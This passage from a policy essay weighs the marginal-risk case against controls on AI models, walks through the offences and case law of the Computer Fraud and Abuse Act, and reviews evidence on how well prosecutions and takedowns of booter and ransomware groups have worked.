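An experiment by Ball shows how the test works. He told GPT-4, in broken English, that he was the IT director of a wastewater plant and needed all employees to reset their passwords. The model wrote a polished email, which a hacker could have sent with a malicious link. Ball took this as evidence that no developer could rule out misuse. The marginal risk is small, however, because a fraudster with good English could have written the email himself. A reader pointed out in the Hyperdimensional comments that a later draft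 of SB 1047 excluded harms from information available elsewhere, so it would not have covered the email. Ball agreed that the bill had improved a great deal, though he still opposed it.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. If five successive models each add two break-ins per hundred firms, each looks nearly harmless compared with its predecessor, but together they double the number from 10 to 20. The NTIA's third condition makes this mistake easy to make. A test that measures only success per attempt also misses a model that doesn't change the success rate but makes attempts so cheap that criminals make many more. Evidence of harm may arrive only after release, when nobody can recall an open-weight model.

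The marginal risk test can justify restrictions as well as count against them. If a model adds a great deal to what attackers can do, the case for controlling it becomes stronger. Anyone who relies on marginal risk therefore accepts that capability controls can be justified, and is arguing about the evidence.

### What a model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the second premise with an attack on a large company's employees. The attacker scans social media, picks out people who have posted personal details, writes to each one and uses the passwords he collects. Narayanan and Kapoor call none of these tasks inherently malicious, although using the passwords seems to be. But a model that receives the earlier tasks separately has no information about their purpose, because the plan exists only in the attacker's code. Training it to refuse anything suspicious only brings back the misuse-use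 tradeoff. Giving it more information about its users might improve its judgement, but would expose their private data to theft.

Anderljung and colleagues concede that harm may depend almost entirely on context that nobody can see during development, and that developers often do not know what their own models can do. Users discovered after release that language models solve problems better when asked to reason step by step. Anderljung and colleagues therefore recommend testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Stoica accepts the same uncertainty but concludes that if nobody can foresee every task and tool, a certificate issued before release is worth little, and oversight should concentrate on behaviour in use.

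Which of them is right depends on whether the developer can correct a mistake. Watching and responding is reasonable for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for one whose parameters it has published.

Cullen O'Keefe, a contributor to *Frontier AI Regulation*, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He argued that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This seems right, because whether a persuasive email is harmful depends almost entirely on its setting, which matters much less for instructions for making nerve gas. Even for weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model, in restrictions on dangerous materials and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Ball also favours stricter policing of the bottlenecks in making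 biological weapons. These are capability controls, which all three accept for physical things but oppose for software.

### Defenders and attackers

The best historical evidence for the third premise comes from fuzzers, which predate language models. These tools feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. They have for years found flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download one. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders got more out of fuzzers than attackers did because defenders had deeper access to the systems being tested. A restriction on AI models would reverse that advantage if defenders obeyed it while determined attackers trained their own models.

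a16z goes further. Its roadmap accepts that AI could let people with minimal skill attack critical infrastructure, but denies that this creates any "net-new incremental risk", because AI strengthens both sides. The conclusion does not follow. If attackers double their successful break-ins while defenders repair 10% more flaws, both have improved and the public is worse off. Anderljung and colleagues had stated the missing condition in 2023: defenders benefit more only if they find and patch flaws more effectively than attackers exploit them.

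Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the claim that defenders need these models but weakens the claim that the models add little risk. The programs in DARPA's contest both found and repaired flaws. Anthropic and its partners found thousands of vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, which is a large marginal contribution unless older tools would have found most of them. The model also built the wolfSSL exploit, a step that a human has to do when using a fuzzer. a16z had published its roadmap four months before Anthropic announced the model.

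None of this evidence measures uplift, the additional harm that attackers can do with a model. To measure it, researchers would have to compare attackers who have the model with attackers who have only the older tools. The Mythos results also come from a restricted release, in which the company chose the users, so they show what defenders can do with a head start. Defenders would not have had that head start if attackers had received the model on the same day and searched the same code.

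Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI may upset the balance between offence and defence, as the first internet worms briefly did. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and want public money spent on defending them. That is sensible, but the money will take time to arrive, and a hospital with one technician may struggle to install even the patches it already receives.

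Defenders can also get the capability before everyone else does. Anderljung and colleagues compare a delayed release to the embargo that security researchers observe when they find a flaw, which gives the affected company time to fix it. This answers much of the third premise, but somebody still has to choose who counts as a defender, and the volunteer who maintains important software may be easy to overlook.

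### Who obeys a licence

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that criminals can ignore a licensing requirement because knowledge of how to build capable models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. Nuclear non-proliferation could rely on controlling enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. A Hoover Institution paper argues that verification is harder for AI development than it was under earlier dual-use regimes. Restrictions would still burden honest developers. ICLE warns that measures to keep a model's parameters secret could effectively close many open-source projects, since sharing the parameters is often their purpose. Ball adds that policing the distribution of software online might require surveillance of digital communication around the world.

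But licensing developers can work even if criminals ignore the law. Training a frontier model costs vastly more than running one, so, as Anderljung and colleagues observed, far more people can misuse such a model than can make one. A rule that binds a few companies can therefore affect everyone who depends on them. It may also burden fewer people. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI whom Ball quotes in Hyperdimensional, prefers rules on the technology because the developer can do all the paperwork and leave users free. This is a good argument against rules on each use of AI, but a weaker one against general criminal law, which requires no paperwork from anyone.

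How long this bottleneck lasts varies widely across the examples in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a better language model. Users posted the parameters of Meta's LLaMA online within a week of its release, in breach of Meta's terms. By 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most.

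A delay of a few months is valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems, though it will not stop a patient attacker. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could provide such a delay. They object to relying on it, because a cheaper training method could end it suddenly and expose a society that has not prepared.

### Thresholds

SB 1047 originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as models with similar performance. Ball pointed out that open models were matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, with a small fraction of its parameters. A threshold based on computation alone therefore misses efficient models, but one that also counts performance covers the small companies it was meant to spare.

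a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup* calls any number written into law "a time bomb", given how quickly processors improve. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) identifies a different problem. Developers have begun to improve models by having them reason for longer when they answer, and a threshold based on the scale of training does not capture this.

These facts are strong evidence against fixed numbers but weaker evidence against thresholds in general, which Anderljung and colleagues proposed only as an initial way to identify models that might be dangerous. Legislators could use a different measure, such as revenue, which a16z itself suggests for separating startups from large developers. They could also let an agency update the number. A later draft of SB 1047 would have allowed this from 2027, with a minimum training cost of $100 million. But letting officials change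 the number would give them more discretion, which Ball feared more than an outdated threshold.

### Power and speech

In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (2024), Ball imagines the agency that SB 1047 would have created. Few dangerous models appear, so its staff have little to do and want to prove their worth. Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children at home with frontier models, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions complain to legislators. The agency has no authority over education, but it holds the developers' safety certificates, and the legislators who set its budget would like it to review them again. It finds fault with the certificates, a lawsuit follows, and the next year the agency gets more staff and wider powers.

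Because a frontier model has so many uses, even an honest official who can block it for one reason has leverage over all of them. ICLE finds a similar danger in the term "dual-use", which fits virtually any tool, including encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of controls to say in advance where they would stop, such as whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or restrict where researchers may travel. Without such limits, Kapoor and Narayanan expect demands for government power to grow as the models advance.

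A commenter on Ball's essay thought that modest regulation might prevent something worse, because if there is no agency when a scandal breaks, politicians will panic and pass a new law that is probably broader. Events in June 2026 support both views. The Commerce Department used an undisclosed order to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, which is the kind of power Ball feared. It acted under existing export law, so not having a special AI regulator did not prevent this. Prosecutors can also abuse vague criminal statutes.

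The free-speech objection is narrower. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that, in its first draft, would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime, so the offence depended on mens rea, as advocates of conduct law want. The US government also retreated from its controls on encryption software, partly because of court rulings on code as speech. This history helps a developer who wants to publish a model's code or parameters more than a company that sells access to a model on its own servers. A program that can break into a bank by itself is also harder to describe as speech.

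## What does the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibit?

The CFAA is the main basis for the claim that most of the hacking people fear is already a crime. Congress passed the first version in 1984, after well-publicized break-ins had shown how poorly theft and trespass law fit computers. An intruder who copies a file leaves the original in place, so it is hard to call the copying theft. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime* (2014) describes the Act as filling gaps in other federal law rather than as a comprehensive code. The Act does not define "authorization", its central term.

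### The offences

The broadest offence in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* is subsection (a)(2). It applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds authorized access, and obtains information from a "protected computer". That term now covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which includes at least every computer connected to the internet. The prosecutor does not have to show that the defendant damaged or sold anything, or meant any harm.

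The other main offences add a further wrong to the intrusion, or replace the intrusion with something else.

| Offence | Act | State of mind | Required harm | Longest prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Unauthorized or excessive access that obtains information | Intent to access | None beyond obtaining the information | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| (a)(4) | Unauthorized or excessive access that furthers a fraud | Knowledge, and intent to defraud | The offender obtains something of value | 5 years |
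| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code or command that causes damage | Knowledge about the sending, intent about the damage | Damage | 1 year, or 10 with a listed harm |
| (a)(5)(B) | Access without authorization that causes damage | Intent about the access, recklessness about the damage | Damage | 1 year, or 5 with a listed harm |
| (a)(5)(C) | Access without authorization that causes damage and loss | Intent about the access, none about the damage | Damage and loss | 1 year |
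| (a)(6) | Trafficking in passwords or similar information | Knowledge, and intent to defraud | None | 1 year |
| (a)(7) | Sending a threat or demand connected with hacking | Intent to extort | None | 5 years |

An (a)(2) offence becomes a felony if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private gain, acted to further another crime or a tort, or took information worth more than $5,000. For the damage offences, the listed harms are $5,000 of loss within a year, interference with somebody's medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, damage to certain government computers, and damage to ten or more protected computers within a year. Intentional damage that causes death can bring a life sentence. (Two further offences protect national defence secrets and the government's own non-public computers.)

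The fraud offence has an exception for people who obtain only computer time worth no more than $5,000 in a year. The extortion offence covers threats to damage a computer or leak stolen data, and demands for money after the damage is done, as in ransomware attacks.

Trafficking in passwords is the closest the Act comes to a tool offence. Someone who sells a hospital's login details to a fraudster commits a crime if he intends to defraud, even if he never touches the hospital's computers. The offence probably does not cover selling a program that finds flaws, because the Supreme Court has linked it to credentials that let a user into a computer. Prosecutors who pursue people who write hacking tools usually need another legal theory, such as conspiracy.

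### Damage and recklessness

In the Act, "damage" covers corrupting data or software and making a system harder or impossible to use. An intruder causes damage by deleting patient records, but not by only reading them. The three damage offences differ mainly in the intent they require.

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. The worm spread through flaws in programs for sending email and looking up other users, through trusted connections between machines, and by guessing passwords. Morris designed it to check whether a computer already had a copy before adding another. But he feared that administrators would block the worm by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer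 reported one. This produced so many copies that computers at universities and military sites around the country crashed or became unusable.

Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York disagreed and upheld his conviction, because the law at the time required intent only for the access. The court also rejected his argument that he had merely exceeded his legitimate access. He had used the mail and lookup programs to get into other people's computers, which the programs were not intended to do, and the worm had guessed passwords on machines where he had no account. The worm selected its targets automatically, but the court treated the access as Morris's.

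Congress rewrote the damage offence in 1994 and 1996, and the present version grades it by the offender's fault. Under (a)(5)(B), the unauthorized access must be intentional, but the damage need only be reckless, meaning that the offender knew of a substantial risk and took it anyway. Suppose an intruder breaks into a hospital's network to look around and runs a scanner that he knows often crashes old medical equipment. If the equipment crashes, he has intentionally accessed the network without authorization and recklessly damaged it. If he had no idea that the scanner was dangerous, (a)(5)(C) still applies, with a lower maximum sentence. Morris would fall under one of these two provisions today. A prosecutor could argue that he was reckless because the check against extra copies shows that he had seen the danger.

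If a tester hired by the hospital runs the same scanner just as carelessly on machines he has permission to enter, he commits neither offence, because he has authorization. Nor does a technician who mistypes an address and scans a stranger's server, because he did not intend that access, and recklessness about entering someone else's computer is not enough. (B) and (C) also do not cover an employee who has access to only part of a system and goes beyond it, because they apply to access "without authorization" but not to access that exceeds it. He can still commit the intentional offence in (A), which does not depend on access. (A) therefore covers both a system administrator who plants a program to wipe his employer's files and an attacker who floods a website with traffic from outside.

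### Attempts, penalties and foreign computers

Subsection (b) covers attempts and conspiracies. The maximum sentence for an attempt is generally the same as for the completed crime, and for the more serious damage offences the court asks what harm the attempt would have caused if it had succeeded. The Act therefore follows Shavell's middle course of punishing a dangerous act whether or not it injures anyone. (The detailed penalty provisions mention attempts but not conspiracies, which is untidy drafting.)

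A second conviction usually doubles the maximum term or raises it further, to ten years for (a)(2) and twenty for reckless or intentional damage. Typical sentences are shorter. The court must also order the offender to forfeit the equipment he used and whatever he gained from the crime, though the order recovers money only if investigators can find it.

The Act applies to people and computers abroad. Someone in Lisbon who breaks into an Ohio hospital's server commits a federal crime. A protected computer can also be outside the United States if its use affects American commerce or communication, so someone who breaks into a Lisbon company's server may be committing a federal crime if American customers depend on it. However, the Act gives the FBI no power to arrest anyone in Lisbon, and in practice investigators can pursue far fewer people than the Act covers.

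### Suing under the Act

Under subsection (g), anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue the violator for compensation or an injunction. The conduct must involve one of the first five listed harms, and companies usually rely on a loss of at least $5,000. "Loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, so a company can meet the threshold even if the intruder damaged nothing. At $100 an hour, fifty hours of staff time spent investigating would be enough. A plaintiff who relies only on the financial threshold can recover only economic damages. All plaintiffs must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

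The same subsection bars suits under it for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". A hospital can use the CFAA to sue the intruder, but not the company whose careless programming let him in. It also cannot use the CFAA to sue the maker of a hacking program merely for careless design. The bar covers only actions "under this subsection", so it does not affect ordinary negligence claims under state law.

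### Where authorization ends

Three later cases show how courts have defined the limits of authorization. They involve a website that withdrew permission, a police officer who misused access he had been given, and a company that arguably did not need permission.

Power Ventures ran a site that let people manage several social networks in one place. In December 2008 it offered $100 to users who recruited enough friends, and with its users' consent it sent invitations through their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet address, but Power switched to other addresses to keep going. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states held that Power could at first reasonably have believed that its users' consent was enough, but that after the letter it knew Facebook had revoked permission, so its later access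 was without authorization. Breaking Facebook's terms of use would not by itself have violated the Act. Facebook met the $5,000 threshold by counting the time its employees spent dealing with Power. *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over an AI shopping agent, also raises the question of whether an account holder's consent can outweigh the website's refusal.

Nathan Van Buren was a police sergeant in Georgia. An acquaintance working with the FBI offered him around $5,000 to look up a licence plate, supposedly to find out whether a woman was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search with his own valid login, although his department allowed such searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorized access, and he received 18 months in prison. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

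The Act defines exceeding authorized access as using one's access to obtain information that one "is not entitled so to obtain". The majority relied heavily on the word "so", which it read as referring back to the use of a computer that one may lawfully access. If an employee's login lets her open Folder Y, she does not violate this clause by opening it for a bad reason. If Folder X is closed to her, she violates it by getting in, even if she could have asked for a paper copy of the same file. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". The original 1984 law expressly covered people who used their access for an improper purpose, but Congress removed those words in 1986.

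Justice Thomas argued in dissent that permission to use someone's property normally depends on the circumstances. Under the majority's rule, a bank clerk who looks up a former partner's account for private reasons may commit no offence under this part of the Act if the bank's system lets her see it. Other laws, such as those on bribery or privacy, may apply. But the rule leaves a considerable gap in a law about misuse, because the Court would not let an employer's policy define a federal crime.

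The Court expressly left open whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized, or whether a contract or policy can too. This leaves some doubt about Power Ventures, in which the company lost because of a letter as well as a technical block.

In 2017, LinkedIn sent a similar letter to hiQ Labs, which collected information from public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the court that had decided the Power Ventures case reached a different result. Anyone with a web browser could read the profiles without a password, so there was no barrier to access, and a letter probably could not create one. The court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it found only that hiQ had raised serious questions about whether the Act applied. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement,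 and the case ended in December 2022 with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. Contract law could still restrict scraping even though the Act largely no longer did.

### How a law against hacking became too broad

The CFAA shows that a conduct law can be vague and give officials too much discretion, faults that advocates of conduct law often find in controls on technology. Before 2021, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether breaking a rule on computer use was a crime, so a clerk in Florida risked prosecution for something that was only a disciplinary matter in California. The Supreme Court observed that the broad reading would criminalize a "breathtaking amount" of ordinary activity, including sending a personal email from a work computer. Under that reading, liability would depend on whether an employer had happened to phrase its policy as a limit on use or a limit on access.

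The best-known prosecution of that period was against Aaron Swartz, a programmer and campaigner for free access to information. In late 2010 and early 2011 he used the network at MIT, which was open to visitors, to download more than four million articles from JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals. When JSTOR and MIT blocked his computer, he changed its addresses, and he eventually connected a laptop directly to the network in a wiring closet. JSTOR recovered its files and settled with him without a lawsuit. Federal prosecutors nevertheless charged him in July 2011 and announced that he faced up to 35 years in prison. A second indictment raised the felony charges to thirteen, eleven of them under the CFAA. Swartz died by suicide in January 2013, before his trial. The chief prosecutor said afterwards that her office would have recommended a six-month sentence if he had pleaded guilty.

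No court decided whether Swartz's access was unauthorized. Orin Kerr, a law professor and former computer-crime prosecutor who favours a narrow reading of the Act, thought the charges were a fair application of the law as it stood. If he was right, the problem was more the statute than the prosecutors. The gap between six months and 35 years gave the government great leverage over a defendant who had a real argument about what the law meant. In 2013 Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden proposed "Aaron's Law", which would have limited the Act to people who bypass technical or physical barriers, but Congress did not pass it.

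Even that reform might not have protected Swartz, because he had bypassed several blocks. *Van Buren* might not have helped him either, since a court could find that each block denied him access.

### Security researchers

Security researchers face a different difficulty. Suppose a researcher notices a customer number in the address of her account page on a shop's website. She changes one digit to test whether the site will show her someone else's account, and it does. She has found a serious flaw, but she has also obtained information from an area that was closed to her. Because *Van Buren* makes motive irrelevant, it helps a corrupt policeman who has a valid login but not a well-meaning researcher who lacks permission. The Record's *Justice Department softens enforcement of hacking law in 'good faith' cases* notes that researchers and civil-liberties advocates have long called the Act overly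 broad.

The Justice Department responded in May 2022 with a new charging policy, set out in section *9-48.000* of its manual for federal prosecutors. Prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and intended to do, good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw in good faith, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what she learns primarily to make that kind of product, or its users, safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify. Swartz probably would not have qualified either, because he was collecting articles rather than testing security.

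The policy also limits charges against everyone else. Prosecutors will not charge people merely for breaking a website's terms of service, such as by embellishing a dating profile, or for paying bills at work. They will charge someone with exceeding authorized access only where code or configuration divides the computer into areas, with a narrow exception for agreements that bar a person from particular files in all circumstances. They must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. A clear cease-and-desist letter still counts as withdrawing permission once the recipient has read and understood it, much as in the Power Ventures case.

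It is uncertain how much this changed in practice. iTnews' *'White hat' hackers no longer risk prosecution by the US* reported that the previous policy, from 2014, had discouraged research, but the Deputy Attorney General, Lisa Monaco, said that the department had never been interested in prosecuting good-faith work. Both can be true, because a researcher who cannot predict what prosecutors will do may avoid a system even if none would have charged her. By its own terms, the policy creates no enforceable rights, and a later administration can withdraw it. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that it also has no effect on civil suits, so the shop in the example could spend $5,000 investigating the researcher's discovery and then sue her to recover the money.

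Companies can remove much of this risk themselves, because the owner's permission removes the central element of the offence. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) describes a standard promise that organizations can adopt to treat good-faith research on their AI systems as authorized and not to take legal action over it. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting vulnerabilities, introduced a similar promise for ordinary software in 2022. But the AI promise covers only systems that the adopting organization owns or controls, and the firms that most need outside testing may be the least likely to adopt it. State legislators have not filled this gap. Disclose.io, whose blog covers security research and policy, examined ten state bills on frontier AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) and found no safe harbour for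 AI-assisted research in any of them.

### Changes since 2022

Congress has not changed the statute since the Justice Department issued its policy on good-faith research, and the policy also appears to be unchanged. The U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* lists no amendment after October 2020, when Congress added voting systems to the definition of a protected computer. How the Act applies to intrusions by AI agents is unsettled, as Johnson (2026) reported in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a proposal to extend the Act to the agents' operators and developers.

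Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026 (analysed in Mondaq's *AI Authentication Management*) changed how the government uses the Act by directing the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. A person who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers is now more likely to attract a federal prosecutor's attention, although the order creates no new offence.

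A presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026 goes further. According to Mondaq's *License To Hack*, it lets vetted private companies break into and disrupt the systems of foreign criminal groups under government supervision, with written approval for each set of operations. They may have to post a bond of at least $1 million. The CFAA has always exempted lawfully authorized investigations by law enforcement agencies, and the programme presumably relies on that exemption, since it treats the companies' work as part of federal law enforcement. But the programme rests on executive action alone and gives the companies no new legal protection, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches Program For Private Sector Cyber Operations*. If a company damages an innocent firm's server by mistake, the memorandum does not shield it from a lawsuit.

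## How well has prosecuting hackers worked?

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims, received 1,008,597 complaints, up from 859,532 the year before. The losses came to $20.877 billion, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* attributes more than $17.7 billion of that, about 85%, to fraud, mainly fake investments, by people who may never have broken into a computer.

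Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, accounted for just over 3,600 complaints and $32.3 million in losses, according to Security Point Break (2026). The FBI considers the loss figure too low because many victims leave out downtime and repairs. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, expects its count of worldwide ransom payments for the same year to approach or exceed $900 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. The FBI total is therefore too broad to measure hacking and misses much of the damage hackers do.

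Few offenders reach a federal court. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* cites a US Sentencing Commission report that counted 2,590 people sentenced between 2014 and 2021 for offences involving hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web, or about 324 a year. The count isn't limited to CFAA cases and could include someone who sold drugs online for bitcoin, so the number sentenced for hacking alone must be lower.

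### Three arrests per thousand complaints

*To Catch a Hacker* (Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, 2018), published by the think tank Third Way, gives the best-known estimate of how often police catch hackers. It divides the arrests made in 2016 by the complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received that year. It counts 581 arrests by state and local police and 251 by the Secret Service. The FBI no longer published its own figure, so the paper assumes it made about as many arrests as in the previous two years, when it made 105 and 49. The paper gives the total as 871 to 927, although its figures add up to 881 to 937. With 298,728 complaints, the arrest rate is about 0.3%. If only one victim in six reports the crime, the rate falls to about 0.05%. By comparison, police cleared about 18% of property crimes and 46% of violent crimes that year.

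The method's weakness is that the complaints include frauds and privacy offences, while the state and local arrests are for hacking alone. Eoyang and colleagues thought that at most 193,700 of the complaints described serious breaches or attempts. Using that number instead would raise the rate to almost 0.5%, which is still very low.

A larger problem is that the IC3 counts victims and the police count offenders. If one man attacks 300 companies and the FBI arrests him, the arrest rate per incident is 0.33%, even though the police have caught every offender. The estimate shows that most incidents lead to no arrest, but it doesn't measure a hacker's chance of being punished over his career.

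Third Way's later papers, including *Where Are We Now?*, written during the Covid-19 pandemic, repeat the estimate of three arrests per thousand incidents without improving on it. The GAO, the federal audit office, says the United States still lacks comprehensive data on cybercrime. A 2022 law, the Better Cybercrime Metrics Act, requires the Justice Department to develop a common classification of these crimes and to collect police reports of them.

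### Attack-for-hire websites

The best evidence on whether enforcement reduces attacks is about denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters carry out these attacks for customers, who typically pay $10 to $20 a month, often to knock an opponent out of an online game. Running a booter or buying an attack is illegal in most countries, but operators interviewed by researchers in 2014 weren't worried about the police.

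Booters are useful to study because outsiders can count their attacks. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, drew on five years of records from decoy computers that booters had unwittingly used to amplify their traffic, and on the running totals of attacks that booters advertise on their own sites. They used the decoy data to model the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and for seasonal changes such as school holidays. They found five periods when the actual number fell well below the model's prediction, each close to a widely reported event.

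| Event | Average fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A US court sentences an author of Mirai, a program for hijacking devices, amid other police action, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
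| A UK court sentences a teenager over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |

Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases have no consistent effect, despite the large fall after the Mirai sentence. That fall varied greatly between countries and coincided with other disruptions. A two-year sentence in April 2017 for the operator of another booter, Titaniumstresser, was not followed by a significant drop. Closing many booters at once worked better than closing one, because customers had trouble finding a replacement.

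The researchers found the drops first and looked for explanations afterwards, so some of the matches are probably coincidences. Events also overlapped. An international operation that led to 34 arrests of suspected booter users took place in December 2016, during the 13 weeks of lower attacks that the study attributes to HackForums. Differences between countries are better evidence that the police caused some of the falls. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in Germany, Poland, France and the United States but did not change significantly in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

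Two of the most successful measures did not involve punishing anyone. HackForums closed its market after its owner spoke to an FBI agent, which is closer to restricting access to a tool than to prosecuting its users. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on British addresses stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones kept rising. Collier and colleagues think the advertisements worked because many young users had believed that booting was harmless and effectively legal. They doubt that customers were recalculating their chance of arrest. If so, telling people about a criminal law can prevent some offences, but it will not work on ransomware gangs that already know they are breaking the law.

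A second study found that a larger operation had less lasting benefit. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, and in May 2023 it seized another 13. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that over half the booters from the first wave returned, typically within a day, and all those from the second did. The revived sites attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than the originals. Yet attacks worldwide fell by only 20–40% after the first wave, recovered within about six weeks, and did not fall significantly after the second. The 20–40% drop may overstate the effect of the first seizures, since attacks often dip around Christmas.

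Vu and colleagues suspect that new booters replaced the old ones because demand remained. But the operation had some effect. Twenty-three booters in the first wave never came back, and forum users were more worried about arrest than they had been five years earlier.

### Ransomware gangs

Many ransomware gangs run public "leak pages" where they post the names and stolen files of victims who refuse to pay. *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, 2024) uses 12,250 such postings to examine what 134 groups did after arrests, sanctions, server seizures, freezes of cryptocurrency, or the release of free decryption software. Of the 17 groups whose leak pages were still active when the authorities acted, seven stopped, eight continued and two adopted a new name. Those that continued usually listed fewer victims afterwards.

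This evidence is encouraging but weak. Meurs and colleagues cite an average lifespan of 70 days for ransomware brands in 2022, so some of the seven would probably have disappeared without police action. Members of a group that stops posting may also have joined another gang, which a count of leak pages would miss.

A takedown can badly weaken a criminal group without destroying it, as happened with LockBit. The group supplied ransomware to affiliates, who carried out the attacks and shared the proceeds. In February 2024, an international operation led by the UK's National Crime Agency, Operation Cronos, took control of its servers. The World Economic Forum's *LockBit* (2024) describes how the agency replaced the gang's website with an exposé that included decryption keys for victims, news of two arrests and a $10 million reward for information about the alleged leader. LockBit was back online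 within days, according to GI-TOC's *The LockBit takedown*, but its affiliates now had reason to doubt that it could protect them. *Inside LockBit* (2025) cites Chainalysis's finding that the group's revenue fell by almost 80%.

The wider ransomware trade adapted, and TechTarget cites a count of 138 groups that claimed victims in 2025, up from 98 in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the number of victims rose by 50% in 2025 while payments fell by 8%, so gangs earned almost 40% less per victim. The share of victims who paid fell from 63% to 29%. Takedowns may have contributed to this fall by making gangs seem less trustworthy, but better backups could also have caused it. An attack that takes down a hospital's systems still does harm even if the hospital refuses to pay.

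The studies point to different ways for police to use their limited resources. Meurs and colleagues recommend frequent small operations over a single large one, whereas Collier and colleagues found that large operations had the longest-lasting effects on booters. Neither study is large enough to settle the question, but both could be right because the crimes differ. A gang depends on a reputation that repeated embarrassment can ruin, while a booter's customers can easily switch to another unless most of the alternatives are gone too.

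### Why offenders escape

Investigators first have to identify the attacker. In 2018 a program called SamSam disabled about a third of Atlanta's city services and locked files at a hospital in Indiana. When Third Way published its estimate that autumn, it said the attackers were still at large and probably expected never to be caught. Before the end of the year, investigators had identified the attackers and prosecutors had charged two Iranian men, but Iran does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

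Safe havens like this protect many of the most important offenders. TechTarget reports that the United States has no extradition treaty with dozens of countries, including Russia and China. Prosecutors have accused Dmitry Khoroshev of running LockBit and Maksim Yakubets of leading another gang, Evil Corp, and both are believed to be in Russia. Most of those convicted are affiliates and middle-ranking members who live in, or travel to, countries that cooperate. Deniss Zolotarjovs, who negotiated with ransomware victims, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in May 2026 after Georgia extradited him to the United States.

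Treaties have not solved this problem. More than 80 countries have ratified the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, but Russia and China have not joined it. By mid-2026, the newer United Nations convention had 74 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect.

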